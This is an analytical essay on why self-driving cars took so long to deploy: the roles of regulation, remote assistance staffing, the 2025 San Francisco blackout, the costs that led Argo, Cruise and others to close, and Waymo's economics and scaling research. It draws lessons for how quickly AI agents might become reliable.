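Many Americans remain wary of self-driving cars. In a recent Gallup poll cited by Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 31% expected them to be in common use within five years, up from 19% in 2018. But only 19% would own or lease one, the same share as eight years earlier, and the share who considered them the safest option fell by five points to 13%. Yet Waymo's paid rides increased tenfold between May 2024 and March 2026. A robotaxi company needs only enough riders to fill a few thousand cars, though public opinion matters more when politicians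 have to vote.

### Which cause mattered when

Before 2020, engineering set the pace. Waymo was allowed to run driverless cars in Arizona but drove only a small fraction of its miles that way, because it wasn't yet ready to remove most of its safety drivers.

Between 2020 and 2023, engineering still mainly set the pace, though California's permits added some delay. Waymo was already giving free driverless rides in San Francisco when the state let it charge for them in August 2023, so the rules delayed its income by less than a year and did not delay the driving itself. Waymo was also free to open in Texas and Florida throughout this period. The permits affected Cruise much more from October 2023, but only after its software and its dealings with officials had seriously failed.

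Since then, the pace in the South and West, where most of Waymo's cities are, has depended on preparing each city and supplying enough cars. In Washington, and perhaps New York, it has depended on the law. The law is a large restriction, since New York City alone has about half as many people as Waymo's 14 cities combined.

Law and engineering have also become harder to separate, because new rules often respond to failures. NHTSA wrote to developers in July 2026 about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). The agency called the problem a "functional insufficiency" rather than a rare edge case. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars had stalled in a power cut and then added to the traffic jams on 4 July. California has since passed a law that, from July 2028, will penalise companies whose cars block emergency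 vehicles for more than 30 minutes, according to Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*. More reliable cars would have given legislators less reason to act, so some of what looks like regulatory delay is caused by insufficient reliability.

### Licences and liability in office work

A company doesn't need a state permit to let an agent write ordinary business software, just as it didn't need one to run driverless cars under Texas's old law. It can start as soon as it trusts the agent. But this is not a strong reason to expect software agents to spread quickly, because reliability delayed driverless cars even where they were legal. The absence of permits removes only a smaller and later part of the delay.

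The rules for licensed professions are more like New York's. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI systems from providing therapy or making treatment decisions, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may still use AI for paperwork and some other support, but they remain responsible for the result, much like a driver supervising a driver-assistance system. An AI therapist could gain several more nines of reliability and still be illegal in Illinois, because the law has no equivalent of California's route from testing with a safety driver to operating without one.

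Liability can have a similar effect without a ban. If an accountant or structural engineer has to sign the work and answer for mistakes, a firm will keep paying someone to review it even when the agent is usually right. About a fifth of American workers hold an occupational licence, though many, such as nurses and electricians, do physical work that a software agent couldn't take over. Most other office jobs have no such legal barrier, but their workers can still organise against automation, as taxi drivers have.

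## The people who still help driverless cars from a distance

Even where cars can legally run without a driver aboard, their operators employ people to help them remotely. Karpathy made this point in his interview with Patel, arguing that companies had moved the person out of sight rather than removed them. But a taxi driver has to be present for all of every trip, while one remote worker can serve many cars. How much human work remains therefore depends on how often the cars need help and how long it takes to give.

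### What happens when a Waymo asks for help

Suppose a delivery van blocks a narrow street, and the only way past it crosses the centre line. Waymo's software stops the car and sends a question to a remote assistance agent, who looks at the scene through the car's cameras. The agent might confirm that the van is parked, or suggest a path or lane, as SlashGear's *Waymo Senate Hearing Reveals The Real People Behind Self-Driving Cars* describes. The software checks the suggestion against the sensor data, then follows or rejects it.

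Nobody watches the car between requests. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the typical one-way delay between car and agent as 150 milliseconds for American centres and 250 for those abroad. The delay hardly matters when a car is waiting behind a van. But a signal takes half a second to travel abroad and back, and a car at 30 mph covers 22 feet in that time, so an agent could not safely steer it through traffic.

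Waymo's agents may only advise its cars, with one exception. Its US-based Event Response Team, which handles crashes and other incidents, can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

The software's ability to refuse bad advice is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the software asks for help when it is unsure and so may have no good grounds for rejecting a wrong answer. That seems to have happened in Austin in January 2026, when a Waymo followed a remote agent's wrong advice and passed a stopped school bus. Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts had asked seven companies about their remote staff, and all of them assured him that their software would ignore dangerous advice. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), cites the school-bus case as a reason to doubt those assurances.

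### Remote driving at Tesla

Tesla also lets its remote staff drive its cars. According to Engadget's *Tesla's robotaxis are reportedly remotely driven by humans, sometimes*, they can take over a car moving at about 2 mph or less once they have tried everything else. Gizmodo reports that they may then drive it at up to 10 mph from offices in Austin and Palo Alto. Tesla told Markey that this happens only rarely.

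Remote drivers were controlling the cars in at least two of Tesla's early crashes in Austin, both with a safety monitor aboard and no passengers. In July 2025, a monitor asked for help, and the remote driver sped up, mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026, another remote driver hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph, Engadget reports. The collision with a tree stump in Houston in May 2026 brings the number of crashes with a remote driver in control to at least three.

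Remote drivers accounted for at least two of the 17 crashes Tesla had reported in Austin by March 2026, while presumably driving a tiny share of the miles. They probably crashed far more often per mile than the software did, but the comparison is unfair to them because they took over only where the software was already stuck, and they had to work through a video link. Markey's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 10 mph moves about four feet in that time. Tesla did not tell Markey how long its delays were.

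### How many cars each agent serves

In February 2026, Waymo had 3,000 cars and about 70 remote agents on duty at any time, including the Event Response Team. That is about 43 cars per agent, though fewer were moving because some would have been charging or parked. By comparison, China's guidelines allow up to three cars for each remote safety officer. Half of Waymo's agents worked in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan.

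The time available per ride is a better measure of how much human work remains. Seventy agents on duty at all times provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo was giving over 400,000 rides a week. Even if the agents were never idle, they could spend at most an average of one minute and 46 seconds on each ride. If a taxi driver averages two rides an hour, the same rides would need about 1,190 drivers on duty at all times, 17 times the number of agents.

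We can't tell from these figures how often the cars need help, and all seven companies refused to give Markey that number. Waymo's staffing would fit very different rates. If each request takes 30 seconds and agents are busy half the time, they answer one request for every six miles that Waymo's cars drive. If each request takes a minute and agents are busy a tenth of the time, they answer one every 57 miles.

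Older evidence suggests that requests for help were once common. A footnote in the letter from Senator Edward J. Markey's office mentions a former Waymo remote operator who reportedly had to intervene around 30 times a day. Waymo had reported only 21 disengagements in California in all of 2020. Remote help that leaves the software in charge might not count as a disengagement, which could explain much of the gap, but the letter says the reason is unclear.

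Under pressure after its October 2023 crash, Cruise revealed more. The New York Times reported that Cruise staff had to assist the cars every 2.5 to five miles. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, replied that the cars were getting remote help 2% to 4% of the time. If requests came at random, a car that needed help every five miles on average would finish only 37% of five-mile trips without any, which is 0.2 nines. Cruise said its cars often requested help before it was clear they needed it, so the software may have been better than that. But the cars were carrying passengers before they had reached the first nine without remote help.

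The kinds of requests can also change as the software improves. In a letter that Markey's office published together with one from the driverless trucking company Aurora (2026), the robotaxi company Motional wrote that about 90% of its requests in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles. That share has since fallen to about 6%. Motional's engineers evidently taught the software to get around such obstacles, but the company didn't disclose its total number of requests, so these percentages don't show how much the total fell.

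Counting cars per agent also leaves out most of the people who keep a driverless fleet running, such as those who clean and charge the cars, talk to passengers and collect cars that can't move. The New York Times put Cruise's operations staff at 1.5 workers per car, while Cruise told CNBC that one remote adviser served 15 to 20 cars. Filling one post around the clock takes about four full-time employees, so remote advisers would have made up no more than a fifth of that staff. The ratio also leaves out police officers and firefighters, who work for the city and sometimes have to move the cars.

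### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights began to go dark around noon. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, and for several hours this mostly worked. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

Sometimes, however, the software asked an agent to confirm that it was safe to cross, and the car waited at the junction for the answer. Waymo had added this check as a precaution in its early days, when it had few cars. This time, 829 of its cars drove in the blacked-out area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Waymo (2026) told the state in a filing that requests surged at about 5 p.m. The agents fell behind, and cars waited at junctions where traffic was already chaotic.

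The delays soon affected emergency services. An ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. encountered a disabled Waymo and arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building, and a dispatcher who called Waymo's hotline about it was still on hold ten minutes later. Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline that evening, including one that lasted 53 minutes, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The mayor finally contacted Waymo himself.

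Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m., but the city received most of its reports of trouble between 6 and 8 p.m. Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though ordinary congestion caused some of these. The car eventually drove on by itself in over 96% of them. Staff or emergency crews had to retrieve the rest, at least 63 according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved, while the city had records of at least four such incidents.

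The agents could not keep up because the requests had a common cause. Suppose 1,000 cars each need help once an hour, at unrelated times, and each request takes a minute. On average 17 agents are busy, and 30 are almost always enough. Now suppose the traffic lights fail, and every car asks for confirmation after each five minutes of driving. Thirty agents can answer only 30 cars a minute, so each car waits an average of 27 minutes for a one-minute answer, and about 850 of the 1,000 are standing still at any time. Waymo's cars asked much less often than this, but a staff large enough for unrelated requests can still be far too small when many cars have the same problem at once.

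Stalled cars can make the queue worse. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which agents answered requests mattered too. He added that if the power cut had taken down wireless communications, the cars could not have received any help.

Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stalls looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He was right that Waymo could have recalled its cars sooner. But engineers had designed the software to wait at the junction, and part of Waymo's remedy was to give the software more information. Staff can now mark a whole region as having a blackout, so one decision replaces hundreds of requests about individual signals. Waymo also added an alert for sudden surges in requests. Both measures should help with the next power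 cut, but an earthquake or a large evacuation could lead cars to send requests that nobody has prepared for.

The city had some warning from an emergency in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on calls to the hotline without getting an effective response. At a hearing in March 2026, the head of emergency management, Mary Ellen Carroll, complained that city crews had become "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles", The Voice of San Francisco reports.

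### What remote help costs and what it can't fix

Remote help let Waymo and Cruise open to the public before their software could finish nearly every trip alone. It can also be cheap long before the software is finished. Suppose a driver and a remote agent each cost $30 an hour, a taxi averages 15 mph, and each request takes two minutes. The taxi driver costs $2 a mile. A driverless car that asks for help every five miles uses 20 cents of agent time per mile, which saves nine-tenths of the driver's cost. The saving is smaller if the company has to keep spare agents for busy periods.

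The next nine would cut the cost of help from 20 cents to 2 cents a mile, and the one after that would save less than 2 cents. If each nine takes the same amount of work, a company soon has little financial reason to keep reducing routine requests. After that, only the failures that remote agents can't fix justify further work. Agents can help only if the car detects a problem and can wait safely for an answer. A car won't request help if, for example, its software mistakes a closed freeway lane for an open one.

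So remote help shortens the march of nines only for failures that the system can recognise. If AI agents mostly fail in this way, the case for a decade of waiting is weaker. An agent that is unsure which of two invoices to pay can stop and ask, and it can usually wait half an hour for an answer, whereas a stopped car may block an ambulance. But an agent that confidently pays the wrong invoice won't ask for help. Copies of one model could also hit the same problem at once, for example when a bank changes its website, and send thousands of requests for help within minutes.

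AI companies have already used hidden human helpers. Presto Automation sold restaurants a voice system for taking drive-through orders. Bloomberg reported in December 2023 that, according to Presto's filings, off-site workers in places such as the Philippines helped with more than 70% of orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that Presto had misled investors about how much human work the system needed. Unlike robotaxi helpers, who might each serve dozens of cars, Presto's workers were involved in most orders.

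How much human time each job takes, including the time of people the company doesn't employ, is a better measure of automation than whether anyone helps at all. By that measure, Waymo's driving was largely automated by February 2026, at under two minutes of remote agents' time per ride, while Presto's order-taking in 2023 probably was not. In *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, Miller (2026) objects to treating Waymo's use of remote agents as a shameful admission. Waymo had already described its remote assistance publicly in 2024.

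A driverless system should also be safe while it waits for help. Smith argues that a car belongs at Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a safe stop during the wait. If it pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, he thinks it is arguably only Level 3. Most of Waymo's rides would meet this standard, but the cars that stood at dark junctions on 20 December did not.

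## What self-driving cost and who gave up

Even with remote help, a company has to pay for years of work before its cars can earn much. Between 2020 and 2024, Uber, Ford, Volkswagen, General Motors (GM) and Apple each closed or gave away a self-driving programme. Several of those programmes already had cars that could drive around a city.

### Industry totals

Estimates of the industry's total spending range from $16 billion to $231 billion, partly because they cover different years and count different things.

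In early 2020 The Information calculated that 30 companies had spent at least $16 billion developing fully self-driving cars over the previous few years. Waymo, Uber and GM's Cruise accounted for half of that, and Apple, Baidu, Ford and Toyota for most of the rest.

Brookings' *Gauging investment in self-driving cars* puts investment at nearly $80 billion for the three years to June 2017. That figure is the announced value of more than 160 deals, including acquisitions and investments in makers of chips and sensors. Money spent on acquisitions goes to the previous owners and may not pay for any engineering. The researchers also couldn't see what companies spent internally, so the total leaves out much of the work at Google.

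In October 2022, the usual estimate of spending on self-driving cars was $100 billion, which Jalopnik's *$100 Billion And 10 Years Of Development Later* traces to the consultancy McKinsey. Anthony Levandowski, an early engineer on Google's project, said it was hard to find another industry that had "invested so many dollars in R&D and that has delivered so little". McKinsey's *The road ahead for mobility investment* reports $231 billion in disclosed investment from 2010 to mid-2025. That is more than double the 2022 figure, although McKinsey also found that investment in new forms of transport had slowed since the end of 2021. Some of the increase probably comes from counting more kinds of company.

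The Information's method is the best guide to the cost of the march of nines because it counts what companies spent on development. But its total is badly out of date, as Waymo alone has since raised more than $16 billion.

### Paying for nines without revenue

Driver assistance can earn money early because the owner supervises the car for free, while a robotaxi with a safety driver loses money on every trip. By spring 2019, Uber had built 250 self-driving vehicles and given tens of thousands of rides in them, according to TechCentral, but was still spending $89 million a quarter on the research.

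A hypothetical example shows why an owner might give up on a car that works fairly well. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion a year and gains a nine every two years. Suppose also that it needs four more nines before it can remove the safety driver, and that the business will then be worth $50 billion. An investor who wants a return of 15% a year would value that future business at about $16 billion today and the eight years of spending at about $4.5 billion, so the programme looks like a bargain.

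If each nine takes four years instead of two, the prize is 16 years away and worth $5.3 billion today, while the spending comes to $6 billion. The investor should close the programme, even though the engineers are still making progress and will eventually succeed. A rise in interest rates has a similar effect, as does a competitor likely to succeed first and take part of the prize.

### Argo AI

Ford pledged $1 billion to the start-up Argo AI in 2017. Ford expected to bring Level 4 technology broadly to market by 2021, according to Just Auto. Volkswagen agreed in 2019 to contribute $1 billion in cash and a self-driving subsidiary that it valued at $1.6 billion, and the two carmakers became equal owners. In May 2022 Argo began running cars with no safety driver in Miami and Austin, with its own employees as passengers, but its owners shut the company down five months later.

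Ford (2022) explained the decision to investors on the same day. Its finance chief, John Lawler, thought that profitable Level 4 service at scale was at least five years away. Jim Farley, the chief executive, cited the estimate of $100 billion and pointed out that nobody had yet found a business model that made money at scale. Ford preferred to spend on driver assistance, which it could sell much sooner and to many more customers, and planned to hire several hundred of Argo's staff for that work.

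Ford had $32 billion in cash, so it could have afforded to continue. Doug Field, who ran its advanced technology, thought talented engineers were scarcer than money. But Ford had also looked for partners and outside funding, and Farley acknowledged that raising money from public markets had become harder. He denied that the decision depended mainly on whether Argo was ahead or behind, though he would probably not have told investors if it was behind.

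Ford's $2.7 billion write-off reduced the value of its stake on paper, though people sometimes mistake it for the amount Ford spent. It partly reversed a $3.5 billion paper gain Ford had recorded when Volkswagen bought in.

Lawler's forecast has held up so far. Four years later Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week but had not shown it could make a profit.

### Cruise

GM bought Cruise in 2016. Cruise spent $728 million in 2018, TechCentral reports. Unaudited accounts from GM (2025) show that its costs had grown almost fivefold by 2023, to $3.58 billion. Its revenue that year was $102 million, which left an operating loss of about $67 million a week. Passengers seem to have paid very little of that revenue. GM's accounts cancel out sales between its own divisions, and these adjustments are about as large as Cruise's whole revenue in both 2023 and 2024.

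Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, had predicted that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030, according to Traffic Technology Today. Cruise's revenue would have had to grow nearly 500-fold from its 2023 level to reach that.

After the October 2023 crash and the loss of its permits, Cruise went back to running cars with safety drivers, a stage at which a robotaxi can't pay for itself. GM gave it another $850 million in June 2024, enough to last into early 2025, according to Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra*. GM found some interest among outside investors but decided the remaining work would cost more than it wanted to spend.

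On 10 December 2024 GM stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis and, like Ford, moved the work to driver assistance. GM (2024) blamed the "considerable time and resources" needed to expand the service and an "increasingly competitive robotaxi market". Paul Jacobson, its finance chief, told investors that a robotaxi business would need much more money "beyond the $10 billion we have already invested", according to S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise’s robo-taxi development*. GM expected to save more than half of the roughly $2 billion a year it was spending.

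Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled* reports that Cruise had operating losses of more than $10 billion since 2016 and revenue of under $500 million. It puts GM's investment at only $2.4 billion, so Jacobson's $10 billion may include other investors' money. Barra counted more than five million driverless miles, so $10 billion works out to about $2,000 a mile.

The crash was the immediate cause of Cruise's decline, but a company with its own income might have waited out the suspension. Cruise depended on GM, which was still very profitable in 2024 and could have kept funding it. But Cruise would have needed years to catch up with Waymo, which by then was giving more than 100,000 paid rides a week.

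### Uber and Apple

Uber spent more than $1 billion on self-driving before it gave up. In December 2020 it handed its 1,200-person unit and $400 million in cash to Aurora, then a general self-driving start-up, in return for about 26% of Aurora, Smart Cities Dive reports. The deal valued the unit at about $4 billion, 45% less than when outside investors bought into it the year before, according to Tech Brew's *Uber Offloads Self-Driving and Flying Taxi Units* (2020). Uber paid to get rid of the annual bills but kept a share in any success. It is still in the robotaxi business, as passengers in Austin and Atlanta now order Waymo's cars through its app.

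Apple began work on a car around 2014 but never announced one. In February 2024 it told its staff that it was stopping, after spending more than $10 billion, according to The New York Times. It moved many of the project's engineers to generative AI. The Information had named Apple four years earlier as one of the few companies rich enough to continue for as long as it liked, so a shortage of money can't explain the decision. Apple also had a harder commercial problem than Cruise, because it wanted to sell its own car and had never made one.

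### Who pays for Waymo

Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded Waymo alone until 2020. Waymo then raised about $3 billion that year from Alphabet and outside investors, $2.5 billion in 2021 and, according to Travolution's *Waymo raises $16 billion to deploy its autonomous taxis* (2026), $5.6 billion in 2024. Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) announced another $16 billion round in February 2026, which valued the company at $126 billion. These rounds add up to about $27 billion.

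Investment firms led Waymo's $16 billion funding round in 2026, but most of the money probably came from its parent company, Alphabet. Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026) mentions earlier reporting that Alphabet would contribute $13 billion. If so, outside investors supplied only $3 billion, and even the most successful robotaxi company still depended mainly on a rich parent for funding.

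Waymo doesn't publish its revenue, as Electrek (2026) noted when it reported the new valuation. The research firm Sacra estimates that revenue was running at $125 million a year at the end of 2024 and $355 million in February 2026. Investors had valued Waymo at more than $45 billion in October 2024, so its value and its estimated revenue both grew a little under threefold. Both valuations were roughly 355 times estimated annual revenue, which means investors were still paying almost entirely for what they hoped the company would become.

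### What one robotaxi earns

Sacra's February estimate implies about $17 per ride, given Waymo's 400,000 rides a week, or about $118,000 a year for each of the 3,000 cars Waymo had then. Rides per car also have to be estimated. In November 2026 Waymo had about 4,000 cars and gave more than 500,000 rides a week, or at least 18 per car per day. Dividing Hubbard's figure of 51,000 daily rides in California in September by the 2,100 or more cars that Herger lists for the Bay Area and Los Angeles gives about 24.

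Waymo doesn't publish its costs per car either. In 2021 John Krafcik, then its chief executive, compared the price of a fully equipped car to a moderately equipped Mercedes S-Class, which suggests somewhat more than $100,000. The table uses assumed costs of $125,000 per car, spread over five years, and $30 an hour for each of the 70 remote agents on duty.

| Per car, per year | Rough amount |
|---|---|
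| Fares | $118,000 |
| Car and sensors | $25,000 |
| Remote agents | $6,000 |
| Left for everything else | $87,000 |

"Everything else" includes cleaning, charging, repairs, insurance, depots and customer service, and these costs determine whether a car makes money. If Waymo needed 1.5 operations workers per car, as Cruise reportedly did, and each cost $60,000 a year, their pay alone would come to $90,000 per car and every car would lose money. With one worker for every three cars, $67,000 per car would remain for the other costs. The cars may also wear out in less than five years, because those in California each cover about 63,000 miles a year.

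Empty driving wears out the cars without earning anything. Hubbard reports that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no rider aboard in the third quarter of 2026, up from 41.1% the quarter before. A car drove about 8.2 miles for each ride, up from about 6.7. Human drivers also drive empty to reach the next passenger, but the miles Waymo's cars drove with no ride assigned rose by 50% in one quarter. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was moving cars into new areas. If Waymo was preparing new areas, the waste should be temporary.

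Empty miles also use up remote agents' time. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops in the quarter at which remote agents helped a car, or about one every 206 miles. That rate was the same as in the previous quarter, but the cars drove more miles per ride, so each ride needed more help.

Waymo as a whole almost certainly still loses money. Alphabet combines Waymo's results with those of several smaller ventures, and the group had an operating loss of $4.4 billion in 2024. A single car might already earn more than it costs to run, but nobody outside the company can tell. At annual revenue of $118,000 per car, Waymo would need about 85,000 cars to bring in $10 billion a year, more than 20 times as many as it has.

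### Why AI companies can charge earlier

An AI company can sell a model that still makes frequent mistakes, because customers pay for the model and watch for its mistakes themselves, as a safety driver does in a self-driving car. Among the car companies, only those that sell driver assistance have had this advantage.

The resulting revenue is already very large. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026) gives a figure for the end of July, and *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) followed at the end of September. Both figures are unaudited and come from unnamed sources. They are annual rates based on recent sales, so they don't show what either company earned over a full year. The OpenAI figure is especially uncertain because The Business Times had reported just over $40 billion seven weeks earlier. Even if both figures are a third too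 high, the two companies together take in more in a year than Waymo would in two centuries at its February rate.

This is a strong reason to expect AI companies to keep going where Argo and Cruise stopped. If they spent a tenth of $135 billion a year on making agents more reliable, they would spend more in one year than Cruise's backers invested over most of the company's life. They could also survive a bad year more easily, since customers who check the work themselves would still have a reason to pay.

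But revenue isn't profit, and AI costs far more than self-driving did. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. That is three times McKinsey's total for 15 years of investment in self-driving. Not all of it is for AI, and much of the rest will serve customers who are already paying. Even so, Waymo's funding rounds since 2020 add up to less than 4% of the $725 billion. Alphabet could wait 17 years for a robotaxi business because waiting cost it relatively little. No company could spend on AI at the current rate for that long unless its income grew to match.

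Ford and GM also show that a company may stop short of full automation because its supervised product sells well. Both could afford to continue, but they chose driver assistance because it would pay sooner. An AI company could likewise improve the tools that people supervise instead of working on the last nines. However, it would have less reason than Ford to choose between supervised and unsupervised products. Argo's software and Ford's driver assistance were separate systems, whereas a better language model can improve both a supervised assistant and an unattended agent.

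## Do general AI models start with what driving software had to learn?

A better language model can improve many products at once. Google had no such general model when it began work on self-driving cars in 2009, three years before neural networks became the standard way to recognise objects in photographs. Part of the delay between the first good rides and a dependable service may therefore have been a wait for better machine learning. Developers of AI agents start with a capable general model, so they could skip that wait. If so, Karpathy would be partly wrong that general models don't spare anyone the work.

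### From separate parts to shared models

A typical self-driving system of 2015 worked in stages. One part turned sensor readings into a list of labelled objects, such as cars and pedestrians. Another predicted where each object would go in the next few seconds, and a planner chose a path that avoided them. Engineers used machine learning for some of this, especially the labelling, but wrote many of the rules by hand, such as how much room to leave a cyclist. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes early systems with separate models for detecting pedestrians, for tracking cars and for traffic lights.

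Engineers could usually tell which part of such a system had failed. But each part passed on only what its designers thought the next one would need. The label "pedestrian", for example, leaves out which way the person is looking. Uber's crash in Tempe was an extreme case, because the car's software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it changed her label. The rules also piled up until engineers could hardly maintain them, a state Waymo calls "modular spaghetti".

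End-to-end training removes these handovers. Engineers give a network recorded camera images, compare its steering with what a good driver did, and adjust the whole network at once, so correcting a steering error can also change how it processes the images. Tesla made this switch for city streets in version 12 of FSD, which reached owners in early 2024 and replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. But when the network makes a mistake, engineers can't find and correct a single rule. They have to retrain it with better examples, which may change its behaviour in other situations.

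Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the company's compromise, a large shared model that engineers can train end to end but whose parts still produce recognisable objects and road layouts that other software can check. The full-sized versions are too big to run in a car, so Waymo uses them as "teachers" to train smaller "students". This partly gets around the size limit on driving software, because a car can benefit from a large model without running it.

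### A person waving traffic past a crash

Suppose a crash blocks a lane and a police officer is waving cars around it, across the solid centre line. In a 2015-style system that wasn't built to handle this, the detector labels the officer a pedestrian. The planner has one rule against driving close to a pedestrian in the road and another against crossing a solid line, so the car stops and stays there. To fix this, engineers have to collect pictures of people waving, train a gesture detector and write a rule for when a gesture overrides a road marking. They may need more rules for a firefighter with a torch, or for a passer-by with no authority to direct traffic.

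Waymo's newer system has a fast part that combines data from the cameras, lidar and radar to track where everything is, and a slower part that is a vision-language model, which learns from images and text together. Waymo trained this model using Google's Gemini, so it can draw on Gemini's general knowledge to recognise what the officer is doing, even if Waymo's own driving data contains few similar crashes. The model then passes a hint to the part that plans the car's path, and a separate safety layer checks the plan against physical limits and traffic law.

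The same general knowledge helps with different kinds of rare cases. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire next to a clear lane. The fast part of the system detects free space, while the slower part can recognise the fire and prompt the car to turn around. One model could therefore replace many of the separate fixes that an older system needed. This is the best evidence in driving for Patel's view that general models start with useful knowledge.

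But Waymo considers vision-language models too slow for real-time control and too poor at judging space to drive by themselves. The safety layer may also need exceptions, because the officer is telling the car to do something that traffic law normally forbids.

Recognising the signal is only part of the task. The Waymo that drove into a collision in May 2026 had obeyed a police officer's signal until traffic hid the officer, and Waymo's second freeway recall also involved police directing traffic. We can't tell whether the vision-language model was at fault in either case, but having one evidently didn't prevent these problems.

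### Waymo's scaling study

Language models improve predictably as developers use more computing to train them, a pattern known as a scaling law. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tests whether driving models do the same, using 84 models trained at Waymo. The models had between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, and the largest computing budget was more than 100 times the smallest. The training data came from 5.6 million miles driven manually by Waymo's safety drivers.

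Each model received five seconds of history, including the road layout, the traffic lights and the positions of nearby road users. It then had to predict the next 11 seconds for eight road users at once. It built each path by choosing small movements one at a time from a fixed list, much as a language model chooses words. In a set of Waymo slides, *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, Vanhoucke describes these paths as "sentences in a new language".

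The prediction error fell roughly as *aC*^(−*b*) + *L*, where *C* is the amount of computing, *a* and *b* are constants, and *L* is a floor that more computing doesn't remove. The floor may exist because people on the road are partly unpredictable, or because the data was limited and the inputs were simple.

The best model size grew in proportion to *C*^0.63, where *C* is the computing budget, and the best number of training examples grew in proportion to *C*^0.44. With ten times the computing, the model should be about 4.3 times as large and train on 2.8 times as many examples. At the same budget, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that driving needs less stored knowledge than language, but more examples, because most driving is uneventful.

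If that is right, small onboard computers delayed self-driving less than Patel supposed, at least for prediction and planning. The study can't show whether those computers made it harder to recognise objects in camera images, because its models received a clean list of objects instead of raw images.

A model that predicts recorded traffic well may still drive badly, because its mistakes don't change what happens next in a recording. The researchers therefore adapted the models to control a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time. They counted a run as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. These failures also became rarer with more training, and their rate again approached a floor.

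This pattern is less encouraging than Karpathy's rule because each nine multiplies the computing required instead of adding the same amount. If failures are proportional to *C*^(−*b*), adding a nine takes 10^(1/*b*) times as much computing. For example, if ten times the computing halves the failures, the next nine would take about 2,100 times the computing, and the one after that another 2,100 times as much. A floor on the failure rate makes the later nines harder still. Baniodeh and colleagues caution that their budgets cover too small a range to establish a law for these failures. But if the pattern holds, larger training runs alone would not finish the march of nines.

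### How much of the decade was a wait for better models

Karpathy's early web-browsing agent supports the idea that a project may have to wait for better models. He told Patel that without a language model, the agent had to learn by clicking around until it happened to earn a reward, and rewards were far too rare to learn from. Google may likewise have started on self-driving cars too early, before computer vision was good enough. It seems inconsistent to count the years before good computer vision as part of the march of nines for cars but leave out the years before good language models for agents.

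Tesla's record fits this explanation fairly well. Tesla gave its first rides with nobody aboard to take over about two years after the end-to-end version of FSD reached owners. The earlier software had never reached that stage. But by then Tesla also had newer onboard computers and had limited the cars to a small operating domain.

The evidence from Waymo is weaker. Its city launches sped up as its models improved, but by then it also had more experience and was choosing easier cities. Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix in 2020 with much older models, and in October 2024 its head of research still spoke of "an opportunity to build a Waymo Foundation Model" (Waymo, 2024). The large shared model may have sped up Waymo's expansion, but Waymo became reliable enough for driverless service without it.

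Newcomers should provide a cleaner test, since they can start with modern methods. Axios names Wayve and Waabi, along with Tesla, as companies developing end-to-end systems. Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that purely end-to-end systems did not meet Waymo's "safety bar at the scale that we operate". Wayve, founded in 2017, and Waabi, founded in 2021, have not yet shown otherwise, because neither has a driverless service on anything like Waymo's scale. Nvidia also supplies driving models, which Mercedes-Benz uses for driver assistance, but that use can't show how they would perform unsupervised.

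Better models have not made it easier to prove that a car is safe. RAND's method requires the same 3.9 million miles without an injury whether a fleet's software consists of hand-written rules or one neural network. Waymo's driverless cars took years to cover that distance, but by late 2026 they were covering it in under a week. The time fell because Waymo had thousands of cars on the road, so a newcomer with 20 cars would still need much longer.

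Simulation can replace some of those miles. Waymo simulates tens of billions of miles in which other traffic reacts to its car. It still insists that nothing substitutes for driverless experience, because a supervising human may compensate for a problem before anyone notices it. AI companies could miss problems in the same way if they judge an agent's reliability from work that people correct as they go.

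### Whether AI agents repeat their successes

A general model can bring knowledge to a new job, but an agent working unattended also has to apply it dependably. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), using 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The Princeton group includes Narayanan, who already expected AI to spread slowly. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write in *New Paper* that the group chose its measures before running the experiments, to guard against bias.

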